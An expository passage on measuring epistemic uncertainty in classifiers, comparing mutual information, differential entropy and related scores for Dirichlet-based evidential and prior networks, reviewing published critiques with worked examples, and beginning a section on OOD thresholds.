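Malinin and Gales chose the flat Dirichlet as the training target for unfamiliar inputs because it makes all class-probability vectors equally likely, which seems a natural way to represent complete ignorance. With ten classes, its mutual information is only 0.374 nats, while the highest possible score is log 10, or 2.303. As the number of classes K increases, the highest possible score, log K, keeps growing, but the flat Dirichlet never scores above 0.423.

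### Sure of some class, but not which

Mutual information equals log K only when the averaged prediction is uniform and every individual prediction has zero entropy. The second-order distribution then divides all its probability equally among the corners of the simplex. This represents certainty that the input belongs to one definite class, but complete uncertainty about which one.

A Dirichlet approaches this state as all its parameters fall towards zero, because the exponents α_k − 1 become negative and the density concentrates at the corners. The table shows four Dirichlets for ten classes. All of them predict 10% for each class, so their total entropy is 2.303.

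| Every α_k | Average entropy | Mutual information | Probability of a class after one label of that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.258 | 0.044 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 1.929 | 0.374 | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 1.456 | 0.550 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 2.165 | 0.918 |

With three classes, parameters of 0.1 give 0.84, compared with 0.265 for the flat Dirichlet.

In the bottom row, a single label almost settles which class is correct. Under the flat Dirichlet, the first label raises the probability of its class only from 10% to 18%. The score measures how much we would learn from the next label, so it can be low even when a lot remains to be learned, as it does here.

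The unknown coin can have any bias, while a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss of the trick coin gives 0.693 nats of information about the coin, and later tosses give none. The first toss of the unknown coin gives only 0.193 nats, but seven tosses give 0.716 nats in total, and the total grows without limit with more tosses.

If every α_k is at least 1, the flat Dirichlet has the highest mutual information. This is the case for the networks of Sensoy and colleagues and of Charpentier and colleagues, which add evidence to a starting value of 1. Prior networks and ensembles can have higher mutual information than the flat Dirichlet, because prior networks set α_k = exp(z_k), which can fall below 1, and the members of an ensemble can each be certain of a different class.

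### Six requirements, not all compatible

Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that they think any measure of uncertainty should have:

- Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the second-order distribution is a single point.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when all class-probability vectors are equally likely.
- Spreading the second-order distribution more widely around the same mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version requires both to rise.
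- Moving the distribution towards the centre of the simplex, without changing its shape, does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty. This also has a strict version.
- Moving it anywhere without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

With two classes, the uniform distribution over π_1 has a mutual information of 0.28 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), and the remaining 0.72 bits of total entropy count as aleatoric. The distribution for the trick coin has the maximum mutual information, 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues object that someone who knows that the coin always lands the same way knows something, so this state should not score higher than complete ignorance.

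But the requirement about ignorance conflicts with the strict requirement about spreading. The unknown coin becomes the trick coin if each possible bias p is replaced by a two-headed coin with probability p and a two-tailed coin otherwise. This keeps the mean at one half and spreads the distribution as widely as possible, so a measure that always rises with spread must rate the trick coin above the unknown coin. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) call the requirement about ignorance controversial. Their own epistemic measures rise strictly with spread, so they cannot satisfy it either.

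Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, showed that mutual information can't fall when the distribution spreads around a fixed mean. The entropy of the averaged prediction stays the same, while the average entropy of the individual predictions can only go down. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can fall under such a spread, but their example doesn't show this. It starts with π_1 equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.95 and ends with the uniform distribution, so the mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5, and the mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

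The objection about location is correct. If π_1 is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.039 bits. Shifting the interval to 0.45–0.85 raises it to 0.043 bits, and shifting it to 0.6–1 raises it to 0.068 bits. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.08 for the second interval, which is too high.

This dependence on location is an advantage for finding missing data. In the counting model, a belief reaches a given variance with fewer labels when the probability is near 0.8 than when it is near 0.5. A two-class Dirichlet with the variance of these intervals has a total concentration of 17.75 if its mean is 0.5, but 11 if its mean is 0.8. A score that didn't depend on location would be the same in both cases, despite the difference in evidence.

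Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If total and epistemic uncertainty both start at the same maximum before any data arrive, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the classes overlap. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that with ideal measures, total minus epistemic uncertainty would be at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information avoids the contradiction because it starts below its maximum, but the resulting aleatoric estimate can be wrong. In the counting model, that estimate starts at 0.5 nats, although the true value is 0.693 for a fair coin and zero for a two-headed one.

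### A correct answer to a narrower question

Wimmer and colleagues concede that the values are "clearly correct and meaningful" mathematically. The first toss of the trick coin reveals everything about it, so the score should be at its maximum. They object that the score measures conflict between hypotheses, while people use it as a measure of ignorance.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish the information one label gives about the parameters from the reduction in predictive entropy that unlimited further data would bring. They accept mutual information as the expected value of the first, but only as an estimate of the second, and that estimate can be far off.

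The unknown coin illustrates the error. Its mutual information, 0.193 nats, is also the average amount by which learning the bias would reduce the entropy of the next toss. The actual reduction would be zero if the coin were fair and 0.693 nats if it always landed heads. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities used to compute it are right, and a trained network's may not be. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore suggest reading the score as an approximate measure of how much the model would learn about its parameters in the short run. This explains why the score is useful for choosing data to label, even though it isn't the best choice when the aim is better predictions.

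They also reject the search for one correct measure of uncertainty. A decision-maker should first specify a loss, a number for how bad each action would be under each outcome, and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. That lowest expected loss is the uncertainty. It is the variance if the loss is squared error, and Shannon entropy if the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the outcome. People with different losses can therefore reasonably use different measures.

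This reply explains what the number means, but it doesn't show that the number is useful for finding missing data. For photographs of clearly distinct objects, the trick coin may even describe ignorance better than the unknown coin does, because an unfamiliar photograph usually has one correct label, and seeing that label would resolve most of the uncertainty. When classes overlap heavily, a first label resolves much less.

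### More data, blurred images and unfamiliar shapes

Wimmer and colleagues also looked for problems in trained networks. They used deep ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations with ten samples, trained on between 1% and 100% of the available images. The table gives the mutual information on test images as a percentage of its maximum.

| Training data used | MNIST, ensemble | MNIST, Laplace | CIFAR-10, ensemble | CIFAR-10, Laplace |
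|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 76.6 | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| 2% | 1.5 | 70.3 | 33.2 | 16.8 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 53.1 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 17.9 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

More data generally lowered the score, except with the CIFAR-10 ensemble, where it rose between 1% and 2% of the data. This resembles the initial rise that Fellaji and Pennerath found. The score also differed greatly between methods. With 1% of the MNIST digits, the Laplace approximation gave a score 44 times as high as the ensemble's, so a user can't infer the amount of training data from the value alone or use the same threshold for both methods.

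They also expected the average entropy to rise towards the true aleatoric uncertainty as data accumulated, but it fell in three of the four cases. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's average entropy dropped from 71% of the maximum to 5%. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because most photographs in CIFAR-10 clearly belong to one class, which makes a fall reasonable. In the counting model, the average entropy starts at 0.5 nats and rises if the labels are evenly split, but falls to about 0.05 after 98 labels if they all agree.

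Wimmer and colleagues shrank the images to add noise. At 10% of the original resolution, a digit is three pixels wide and three high. The MNIST ensemble's average entropy rose from 0.5% of the maximum to 53%, while its mutual information rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%. They had expected a clearer increase in epistemic uncertainty, because the boundaries between blurred classes should be harder to learn. But a low value is defensible, because networks trained on many blurred digits can make similar, uncertain predictions, and more digits of the same kind would not improve them much. With the Laplace approximation, mutual information rose more, from 6% to 31%.

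In one experiment, up to 75% of the labels in synthetic data with two measurements and four classes were replaced with random ones. The mutual information of an ensemble of small networks stayed very low throughout, and that of a random forest rose slightly.

In the last experiment, networks learned to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones. Uncertainty rose as the test shapes gradually approached squares, which Wimmer and colleagues regarded as a case of aleatoric uncertainty. The increase was mostly aleatoric with the ensemble, but nearly all epistemic with the Laplace approximation. Both results are defensible, because a square lies between the two classes, but the training set kept the classes well apart and so had few shapes close to a square. Both methods also gave higher uncertainty on irregular polygons, which belonged to neither class. With the Laplace approximation, almost only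 the mutual information rose, whereas with the ensemble the average entropy rose as well.

The experiments provide more evidence about the sampling methods than about the formula, because the same subtraction gave very different results depending on which networks it was applied to.

### Noisy digits that outrank unfamiliar characters

The score's clearest failure is the reversal that Malinin and Gales found with noisy digits. They trained networks on MNIST digits and used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, as the OOD inputs. They then repeated the test with random noise added to the images during training and evaluation. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, although the pixel values ranged only from −1 to 1. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for detecting the Omniglot characters.

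| Network and score | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| MC dropout, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

With MC dropout, mutual information partly worked as intended. It ranked the unfamiliar character above the noisy digit in 79% of pairs, even though the noise made entropy nearly useless. In the prior network, the noisy digit instead had the higher mutual information in about 78% of pairs. Differential entropy, computed from the same Dirichlets, separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the network had learned the difference even though mutual information ranked the groups in the wrong order.

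The likely cause is the forward KL loss, which pushes the parameters below 1 where classes overlap. For example, suppose there are ten classes, and the target parameters are 101 for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others. If a noisy image is equally likely to be either of two digits, the Dirichlet that minimises the loss has parameters of about 0.55 for those two and 0.24 for the other eight, which gives a mutual information of 0.84. If the image is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, every parameter is about 0.27 and the mutual information is 0.94. Both values are more than twice the flat Dirichlet's 0.374, so the ambiguous digits look more unfamiliar than the OOD inputs.

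The differential entropy ranks them correctly. It is between −23 and −24 for both ambiguous digits and −12.8, the highest possible value, for the flat Dirichlet.

This calculation gives the right direction, but the network in the experiment had a target concentration of 1,000 and slightly different target means, and it may not have reached the minimum of its loss. The three overlapping clusters in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* are better evidence, because switching to reverse KL removed the same kind of reversal there. With forward KL, the average entropy had been the same everywhere within the data instead of highest where classes overlapped. The failure therefore seems to come from the loss and the score together. The loss produces parameters below 1, and these give even higher mutual information than the flat target does.

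### Other scores for the same distribution

Some researchers have kept the second-order distribution and changed the number they compute from it. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) replaces the average prediction with a second sampled network. If θ and θ' are independent draws from the posterior, the score is the expected pairwise KL divergence:

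E[KL(π(θ) ‖ π(θ'))]

The idea is older than that paper. Malinin and colleagues suggested the same divergence for regression in 2020, and they cite Malinin's 2019 thesis for the idea. The pairwise divergence equals the mutual information plus the reverse mutual information, E[KL(π̄ ‖ π(θ))], which swaps the arguments of the KL divergence in the mutual information. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) groups all three measures by whether each side of the comparison is a sampled network's prediction or the average prediction. For two networks that predict 90/10 and 10/90, the mutual information is 0.368, the reverse mutual information is 0.511 and the pairwise divergence is 0.879.

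For a Dirichlet, the pairwise divergence simplifies completely. It needs the average of π_k ln π_k and the average of ln π_k, both of which appeared in the derivation of the mutual information. Their digamma terms differ by exactly 1/α_k for each class and 1/α0 for the total, which gives

E[KL(π ‖ π')] = Σ (α_k/α0) (1/α_k − 1/α0) = (K − 1)/α0

This is vacuity multiplied by the constant (K − 1)/K, so the two rank Dirichlets in the same order. The pairwise divergence also grows to infinity as α0 falls towards zero, so it favours the corners of the simplex even more strongly than mutual information does.

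A broader family starts from a scoring rule, which is a loss for predicted probabilities. The rule is proper if reporting one's true belief minimises the expected loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier define epistemic uncertainty in their 2025 paper as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true π before making a prediction. Different rules give different scores:

- The log loss gives the mutual information, E[KL(π ‖ π̄)].
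- The Brier loss, a squared error, gives E[Σ (π_k − π̄_k)²], the sum of the variances of the class probabilities.
- The zero-one loss, which counts errors, gives E[max_k π_k − π_c], where c is the class with the highest average probability.

The last of these is zero when all plausible vectors have the same most likely class, even if they differ otherwise. It is practically zero for a Dirichlet with parameters (58, 1, 1) and about 0.06 for (20, 20, 20), although the total evidence is the same. It measures whether more knowledge would change the decision, so when used to find missing data, it can fail to flag a region where the network would choose the same class with more data.

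A year earlier, the same three researchers proposed a pairwise version of this construction in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024). In this version, the model predicts with a random draw from its distribution over predictions instead of the average. The score is then the expected pairwise KL divergence under the log loss, while under the Brier loss it doubles, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

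Sale and colleagues calculate a separate score for each class, treating the label as a yes-or-no question, and add the scores up. Their entropy version is

Σ E[π_k ln(π_k/π̄_k) + (1 − π_k) ln((1 − π_k)/(1 − π̄_k))]

and their variance version is Σ Var(π_k), the same total as the Brier score gives. The separate terms can be useful by themselves. In one medical scan, a network had little uncertainty of either kind about melanoma but a lot of both about lung cancer and lymphoma. Doctors could then label more examples of the two uncertain diseases rather than of all the classes.

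The table compares these scores for four Dirichlets with three classes.

| Score | (20, 20, 20) | (58, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.265 | 0.844 |
| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.667 | 6.667 |
| Label-wise entropy version | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.410 | 1.415 |
| Sum of variances | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.513 |
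| Differential entropy | −2.93 | −6.19 | −0.69 | −13.02 |

Only the differential entropy is highest for the flat Dirichlet. The other scores would also rank the ambiguous digits of the earlier calculation above the flat target, so none of them would fix the reversal. The sum of variances meets the requirement that a change of location should not matter, but it differs tenfold between the first two columns, which makes it a poor measure of how much evidence the network has.

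Differential entropy has a similar drawback. It is much lower for (58, 1, 1) than for (20, 20, 20), and Malinin and Gales acknowledge that it also reflects data uncertainty. It also has no natural zero, because it falls to minus infinity as the distribution shrinks to a point.

### Parameters below 1 on purpose

Another response is to change the training target so that it matches the score's maximum. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) starts by observing that a prior network can output rather flat Dirichlets both for unfamiliar inputs and for familiar inputs that it misclassifies, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

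The proposed training adds a term to the cross-entropy loss that depends on sigmoid(z_k) for every class, whatever the label. With α_k = exp(z_k), the sigmoid equals α_k/(1 + α_k), so it is one half when α_k = 1 and approaches zero as α_k does. For training inputs, the term has a positive weight, which favors large values of α_k. For OOD inputs, a negative weight pushes these parameters below 1 and moves the density to the edges and corners of the simplex, whereas a smaller positive weight would still produce parameters of at least 1.

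An ambiguous but familiar input should then have a flatter Dirichlet with a single peak, and an unfamiliar input should have one with sharp peaks at several corners. Mutual information ranks these in the intended order. With three classes, an unfamiliar input whose Dirichlet parameters are all 0.1 scores 0.844, while even a familiar input with a completely flat Dirichlet scores only 0.265. Differential entropy would now rank them in the wrong order, with −13.02 for the unfamiliar input and −0.69 for the familiar one.

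The method needs real OOD examples during training. The paper considers using them more practical than generating artificial ones, and reports that it works better. The designer chooses the small parameters as a signal rather than as a count of evidence. Under a flat prior, zero evidence would give parameters of 1, so no number of labels could give 0.1.

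## Whether the learned score tracks the amount of data

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proposes two tests of whether a training loss makes epistemic uncertainty respond to the amount of data. The tests examine the second-order distribution that minimises the training loss on a series of labels at a single input, like tosses of one coin.

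- On average, epistemic uncertainty should never rise as labels accumulate, and at some point it should fall.
- As the number of labels grows without limit, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true class probabilities.

The counting model with a flat prior passes both, because its mutual information is close to 1/(2n) after n labels.

Many evidential losses average an ordinary loss, such as the log loss, over the second-order distribution. Without a further term, such a loss fails the first test. If the labels are evenly split between two classes, the flat Dirichlet has an expected log loss of 1 nat, while a spike at 50/50 has 0.693. The spike has the lower loss however many labels there are. Bengs and colleagues proved that the same happens with every convex loss, including squared error, so a network that fully minimised such a loss would have no epistemic uncertainty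 left after its first label. Designers therefore add a penalty that keeps the distribution spread out.

### Why α0 stays the same

The usual penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. Suppose the true class probabilities at an input are η_1 to η_K. Averaged over the labels, the loss for a second-order distribution Q is

L(Q) = −Σ η_k E_Q[ln π_k] + λ KL(Q ‖ flat Dirichlet)

The Q that minimises it follows in three steps.

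1. The flat Dirichlet has a constant density, so the KL divergence is E_Q[ln Q(π)] plus a constant.

2. Dividing the loss by λ and combining the logarithms gives

L(Q)/λ = E_Q[ln (Q(π) / (π_1^(η_1/λ) × … × π_K^(η_K/λ)))] + constant

3. The product in the denominator is, up to a constant factor, the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η_k/λ. The right-hand side is therefore the KL divergence of Q from that Dirichlet, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are equal.

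The best parameters and their total are

α_k = 1 + η_k/λ and α0 = K + 1/λ

Neither contains the number of examples. With a finite set of labels, the observed class frequencies replace η_k, and α0 is still K + 1/λ.

With two equally likely classes and λ = 0.1, the parameters are (6, 6) and the mutual information is 0.040 nats. In the counting model, the score is 0.110 after two evenly split labels, 0.040 after ten and 0.005 after 98. The evidential score is 0.040 in all three cases, as if there were always ten labels. The table shows how the evidential score changes with λ. The true entropy of the label is 0.693 throughout.

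| λ | Parameters | Average entropy | Mutual information | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.553 | 0.140 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.653 | 0.040 | 10 |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.688 | 0.005 | 100 |

The average entropy, which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, also depends on λ, although the overlap between the classes is the same in every row.

Bayesian updating minimises a very similar loss. The posterior after n labels is the distribution that minimises the sum of the n expected log losses plus a single KL divergence from the prior, so the data outweigh the prior as n grows. The evidential loss instead adds the KL divergence once for every training example, which keeps the balance between the two parts fixed. Bengs and colleagues point out this difference, and note that making λ smaller for larger datasets would restore the decline in uncertainty.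 But then whoever chose λ would be setting the uncertainty. A single λ based on the size of the whole training set would also treat every region as if it contained all the data. With 50,000 images in ten classes and λ = 1/50,000, α0 would be 50,010 for common and rare kinds of image alike.

The score can even rise slightly with more data. After one toss of a fair coin, with λ = 0.1, the parameters are (11, 1) or (1, 11), and the mutual information is 0.035. As further tosses even out the proportions of heads and tails, the parameters approach (6, 6) and the mutual information rises to 0.040, so this loss fails both tests.

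Bengs and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a different way, arguing that a large λ violates the second test and a small λ violates the first. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which take the differential entropy of a single point to be zero when it is minus infinity. The argument about a small λ fails once this error is corrected. The formula for α0 replaces the argument about a large λ with the stronger result that the distribution keeps a fixed spread for every λ above zero.

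The simulation in *Pitfalls* seems to contradict the formula, because uncertainty fell with more tosses. The simulation used squared error and measured the entropy of the fitted distribution after dividing the range of possible biases into 1,000 bins. With λ = 10 and a fair coin, the entropy fell from 9.96 bits after ten tosses, almost the maximum, to 4.87 bits after 100,000. However, for λ of 0.1 or more, the results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, the entropy was 8.19 bits both for 100 tosses with λ = 1 and for 1,000 tosses with λ = 10. Adding the penalty once for the whole dataset, as in Bayesian updating, produces this pattern, so the simulation provides little evidence about losses that add the penalty for every example.

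### Scores measured on growing training sets

The formula describes a network flexible enough to reach the minimum of its loss at every input. Shen and colleagues proved that it covers several methods whose inventors had justified them in different ways. Posterior networks use the same loss apart from a constant, and so do reverse-KL prior networks on their labelled inputs. A prior network that adds 100 to the labelled class's parameter corresponds to λ = 0.01. For squared error, the target distribution is not a Dirichlet, but it still doesn't depend on the number of examples.

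The original method of Sensoy and colleagues is a partial exception because it penalises only evidence for wrong classes. However, its best parameters do not depend on the number of examples either.

Shen and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training four evidential methods on different-sized subsets of CIFAR-10 and measuring the average mutual information on the same test images. The methods were a reverse-KL prior network, both versions of the posterior network, and Belief Matching, which uses the loss derived above. Test accuracy rose with more training images, but the mutual information stayed almost constant. The same happened with points from three Gaussian clusters in a plane.

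The result is most surprising for posterior networks, whose pseudo-counts are meant to grow with the training set. But the encoder and the density model train together on a loss with a fixed target, and they can offset a larger training set by changing how densely they pack the examples.

The average score can stay flat even if the score falls in well-covered regions and rises elsewhere. The formula rules this out at the minimum of the loss, but a trained network may not be close to that minimum.

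Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, found that the uncertainty score of Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network rose with more training data, when it should have fallen. They generated two datasets with two overlapping classes in a plane, so that they knew the true class probabilities, and trained six kinds of model on between 250 and 10,000 points. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted class probability, on test points from the same source as the training data. For the other five methods, including an ensemble and MC dropout, it fell or stayed constant as the training set grew.

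Overlap may explain the increase. With few points, a flexible network can separate the training labels and accumulate evidence for each. As the points become denser, neighbours with conflicting labels are harder to separate, and the loss penalises evidence for both classes. In the earlier calculation with λ = 1, this penalty lowered both parameters to about 1.12. Grefsrud and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they warn against generalising from such simple data.

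The evidence is more favourable for sampled networks. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncertainties from common Bayesian approximations and ensembles change predictably with dataset size in vision and language tasks.

### A reference from retrained networks

A declining score could still be far too high or too low, so Jürgens and colleagues defined a reference distribution that an evidential network ought to reproduce. It is the distribution of predictions at x from many ordinary classifiers, each trained on a new training set of the same size drawn from the same source. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which examples are in the training set.

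They proved three theorems about evidential losses:

- If the loss depends only on the mean prediction and has no penalty, many different Dirichlets minimise it equally well. The same is true of the normal-inverse-gamma distributions used in regression. For counts, the minimum is unique, but it gives the spread that best fits the observed counts, which need not be the spread of the reference.
- If the loss is an average over the second-order distribution and has no penalty, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise it by outputting a spike at every training input.
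- With a penalty towards a fixed distribution, there is always some λ and some input for which the result differs from the reference.

The last theorem does not rule out that a well-chosen λ could work, but the formula for α0 shows that the right λ depends on the amount of data, so no single value works everywhere. For example, if a model estimates class probabilities by counting nearby labels, the Dirichlet has about the right spread with λ ≈ 0.1 where there are ten labels, and with λ ≈ 0.001 where there are 1,000.

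Jürgens and colleagues say the penalty sets an "uncertainty budget". They rewrite the penalised loss as an ordinary loss with a constraint on the epistemic uncertainty summed over all the training inputs. The loss pushes this sum down and the penalty pushes it up, so it settles at a level that λ determines. The budget covers only the training inputs, so it does not constrain the network's output where there are none.

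They compared evidential networks with the reference in a simulation where they knew the true probabilities. The input x was a single number between 0 and 1, but all the training points lay between 0 and 0.5. In that half, the probability of the first class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and then fell back to 0.5. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points, and trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples to estimate the reference. The evidential networks had the same two hidden layers and were trained for 5,000 passes through the data.

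Without a penalty, averaging the loss over the second-order distribution gave very narrow bands around the mean prediction, close to the spikes in the theorem. With λ = 0.01, the bands became wider but still differed substantially from the reference. We would expect this from the formula, which gives α0 = 102 for all three training sizes. A 95% band around a 50/50 prediction would therefore extend about 10 percentage points either way at every size.

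The mismatch was especially large in the half without data, where a user looking for missing examples most needs the score. Jürgens and colleagues also measured the average distance between the two distributions at 100 inputs for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance was relatively high both near training data and away from it, and this pattern changed little even when λ varied by orders of magnitude.

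Further runs showed that the spread also depended on the details of training. Forty networks with different starting weights were trained on the same 1,000 points for up to 15,000 passes. When the unpenalised loss was an average over the second-order distribution, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing at the end of training. When the loss depended only on the mean prediction, the parameters varied widely from one network to the next. A penalty reduced both problems, but it cannot supply information about how many training examples are near a given input.

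The reference is a demanding standard, but it does not always measure missing data. Jürgens and colleagues say that it depends on the type of network, the loss and the training procedure, and should not be treated as the one true epistemic uncertainty. In Young's problem, fresh samples would still contain no examples at input B. If every retrained network made the same default prediction there, the reference would be a single point even though the hidden bit was unknown. The definition also attributes all the variation to the data, whereas Jain and Bates separately measure how much random seeds contribute.

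### Teaching a network the spread of resampled models

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to using a single set of weights. There is then no disagreement between networks to learn from, so the loss has to use an artificial target.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extended the criticism to the general problem of learning a second-order distribution from labels. Suppose one factory makes only fair coins, and another makes coins whose probabilities of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If we toss each coin once and use the result as its label, half the labels are heads in both cases. A loss computed from one label per coin therefore has the same average for both factories, so minimising it cannot reveal which spread is correct.

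Distillation avoids this obstacle because its targets are whole vectors of class probabilities. Shen and colleagues propose a version called Bootstrap-Distill, inspired by the reference distribution. They train 100 ordinary networks, each on a different random 80% of the training images, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The loss is the same as in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, but here the 100 networks differ in their training data.

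On CIFAR-10, the mutual information of the resulting network fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike with the other four methods. The absolute level may still be too low, because random subsets containing 80% of the data overlap heavily. For a simple class proportion, the variance between such subsets is only a quarter of the variance between fresh datasets of the full size. That factor is the same for every dataset size, so it does not affect the decline.

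The improvement was much smaller when Shen and colleagues used mutual information to detect unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged over four OOD datasets was 94.9% for Bootstrap-Distill and 94.3% for Belief Matching, whose score does not fall with more data. A score can thus separate familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well without responding to the size of the training set. For CIFAR-100, the averages were 73.2% and 70.6%, and distilling an ordinary ensemble did better than either, with 75.7%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Bootstrap-Distill's AUROC was 53.4%, close to guessing.

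Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing evidential networks with a type of OOD detector that trains a network to give large total outputs on familiar inputs and small ones on others. In line with this, most of their evidential methods detected unfamiliar images better with a smaller λ, which makes the target α0 larger. Detection also stayed about as good when they replaced the evidential loss with a squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of a fixed target. The bootstrap remedy requires training 100 networks, although only one has to run afterwards.

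### Defences of the evidential score

Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of the score, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing examples to label, depend only on which inputs score higher than others, not on whether the scores are the right size. They suggest that evidential scores may work as rough estimates of how densely the training examples cover the network's feature space, but say this needs more research.

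This answers the objection that the score never reaches zero, since adding a constant to every score would not change the ranking. It does not help compare the amount of data in two regions that both contain training examples. At the minimum of the loss, an input with ten similar examples has the same α0 as one with ten thousand. The mutual information would then rank such inputs by class overlap rather than by amount of data. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.040 where two classes are equally likely and 0.035 where one is certain. The score could still differ between regions with and without data, but that difference would have to come from OOD training examples, a density model or the way the network extrapolates.

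Liu and colleagues agree with the critics that the score does not vanish with more data, but they interpret it as distributional uncertainty, which they distinguish from epistemic uncertainty about the weights. To support this reading, they added increasing amounts of snow, brightness, pixelation and noise to CIFAR-10 images. Vacuity, mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet all rose similarly, while the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble followed a different pattern.

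The distinction clears up a misleading name, and a score for unfamiliar inputs need not fall to zero just because the training set is large. But the agreement between the three evidential scores is weak evidence, since all three are calculated from the same Dirichlet and depend strongly on α0. The ensemble's different response shows that the two methods measure different things, but not that either tracks the local amount of data. Liu and colleagues' method adjusts λ during training based on the total concentration in earlier passes, not the number of similar examples. Under either name, users cannot distinguish a region with little training data from one with plenty if the score is the same in both.

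A more direct reply is an evidential model whose uncertainty does fall. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace the Dirichlet with a mixture of K Dirichlets:

p_1 Dir(α + τe_1) + … + p_K Dir(α + τe_K)

The vector e_k has a 1 for class k and 0 for the others. The network outputs α, the mixture weights p and the number τ, which sets how far apart the K mixture components lie. The distribution for an ambiguous handwritten digit can then have one peak near "7" and another near "9", whereas a single Dirichlet cannot have peaks at just those two corners without changing its spread elsewhere.

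They trained the model on seven subsets of CIFAR-10, from 500 images to all 50,000, and its average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set fell with each increase in data. The original evidential method and a density-based variant, DAEDL, showed no consistent trend. This shows that a network's score can fall as training data grows even if the network wasn't trained to copy a compute-intensive ensemble.

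The reason for the decline is less clear. Yoon and Kim use the sum of the variances of the class probabilities instead of mutual information, and this sum also falls when predictions become more confident. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with more training images, so its average could fall even if the total evidence stayed the same.

The new loss does not reward the network for tracking the number of examples either. It is the expected squared error over the mixture plus the squared error of p. A spike at the true class probabilities minimises both parts, however few labels there are. In practice, limiting how sharply the network's outputs can change helps prevent such a spike. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their model still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty, and call for a training objective that is stable by itself.

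The experiments on growing datasets are also limited because they vary the size of the whole training set and average the score over test inputs. Someone looking for missing data needs to compare inputs within one trained model. Yoon and Kim trained on versions of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far fewer images than others, which would allow that comparison. Their tables for these datasets give results for accuracy and for detecting errors and unfamiliar images, but don't show whether the rare classes had higher scores than the common ones.

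## How well the score flags unfamiliar inputs and errors

A score that doesn't track the amount of training data can still be a useful warning if it ranks the inputs a user should worry about above the rest. The user also needs a threshold for deciding which inputs to flag.

### Setting a threshold

1. Compute the score on familiar inputs that played no part in training.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs that may be flagged by mistake, and set the threshold so that this share scores above it.
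3. Flag every new input above the threshold. The system can then abstain, refer the input to a person, or request a label.

The training examples are unsuitable for step 1 because networks agree more on examples they have already seen. A threshold set using those examples would be too low, and the system would flag too many new inputs.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold lies just below the fiftieth highest score. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 nats for an ensemble of five two-class networks. The table shows three new inputs.

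| Input | First-class probability in each network | Average | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.367 | 0.013 |
| B | 0.90, 0.20, 0.60, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.669 | 0.195 |
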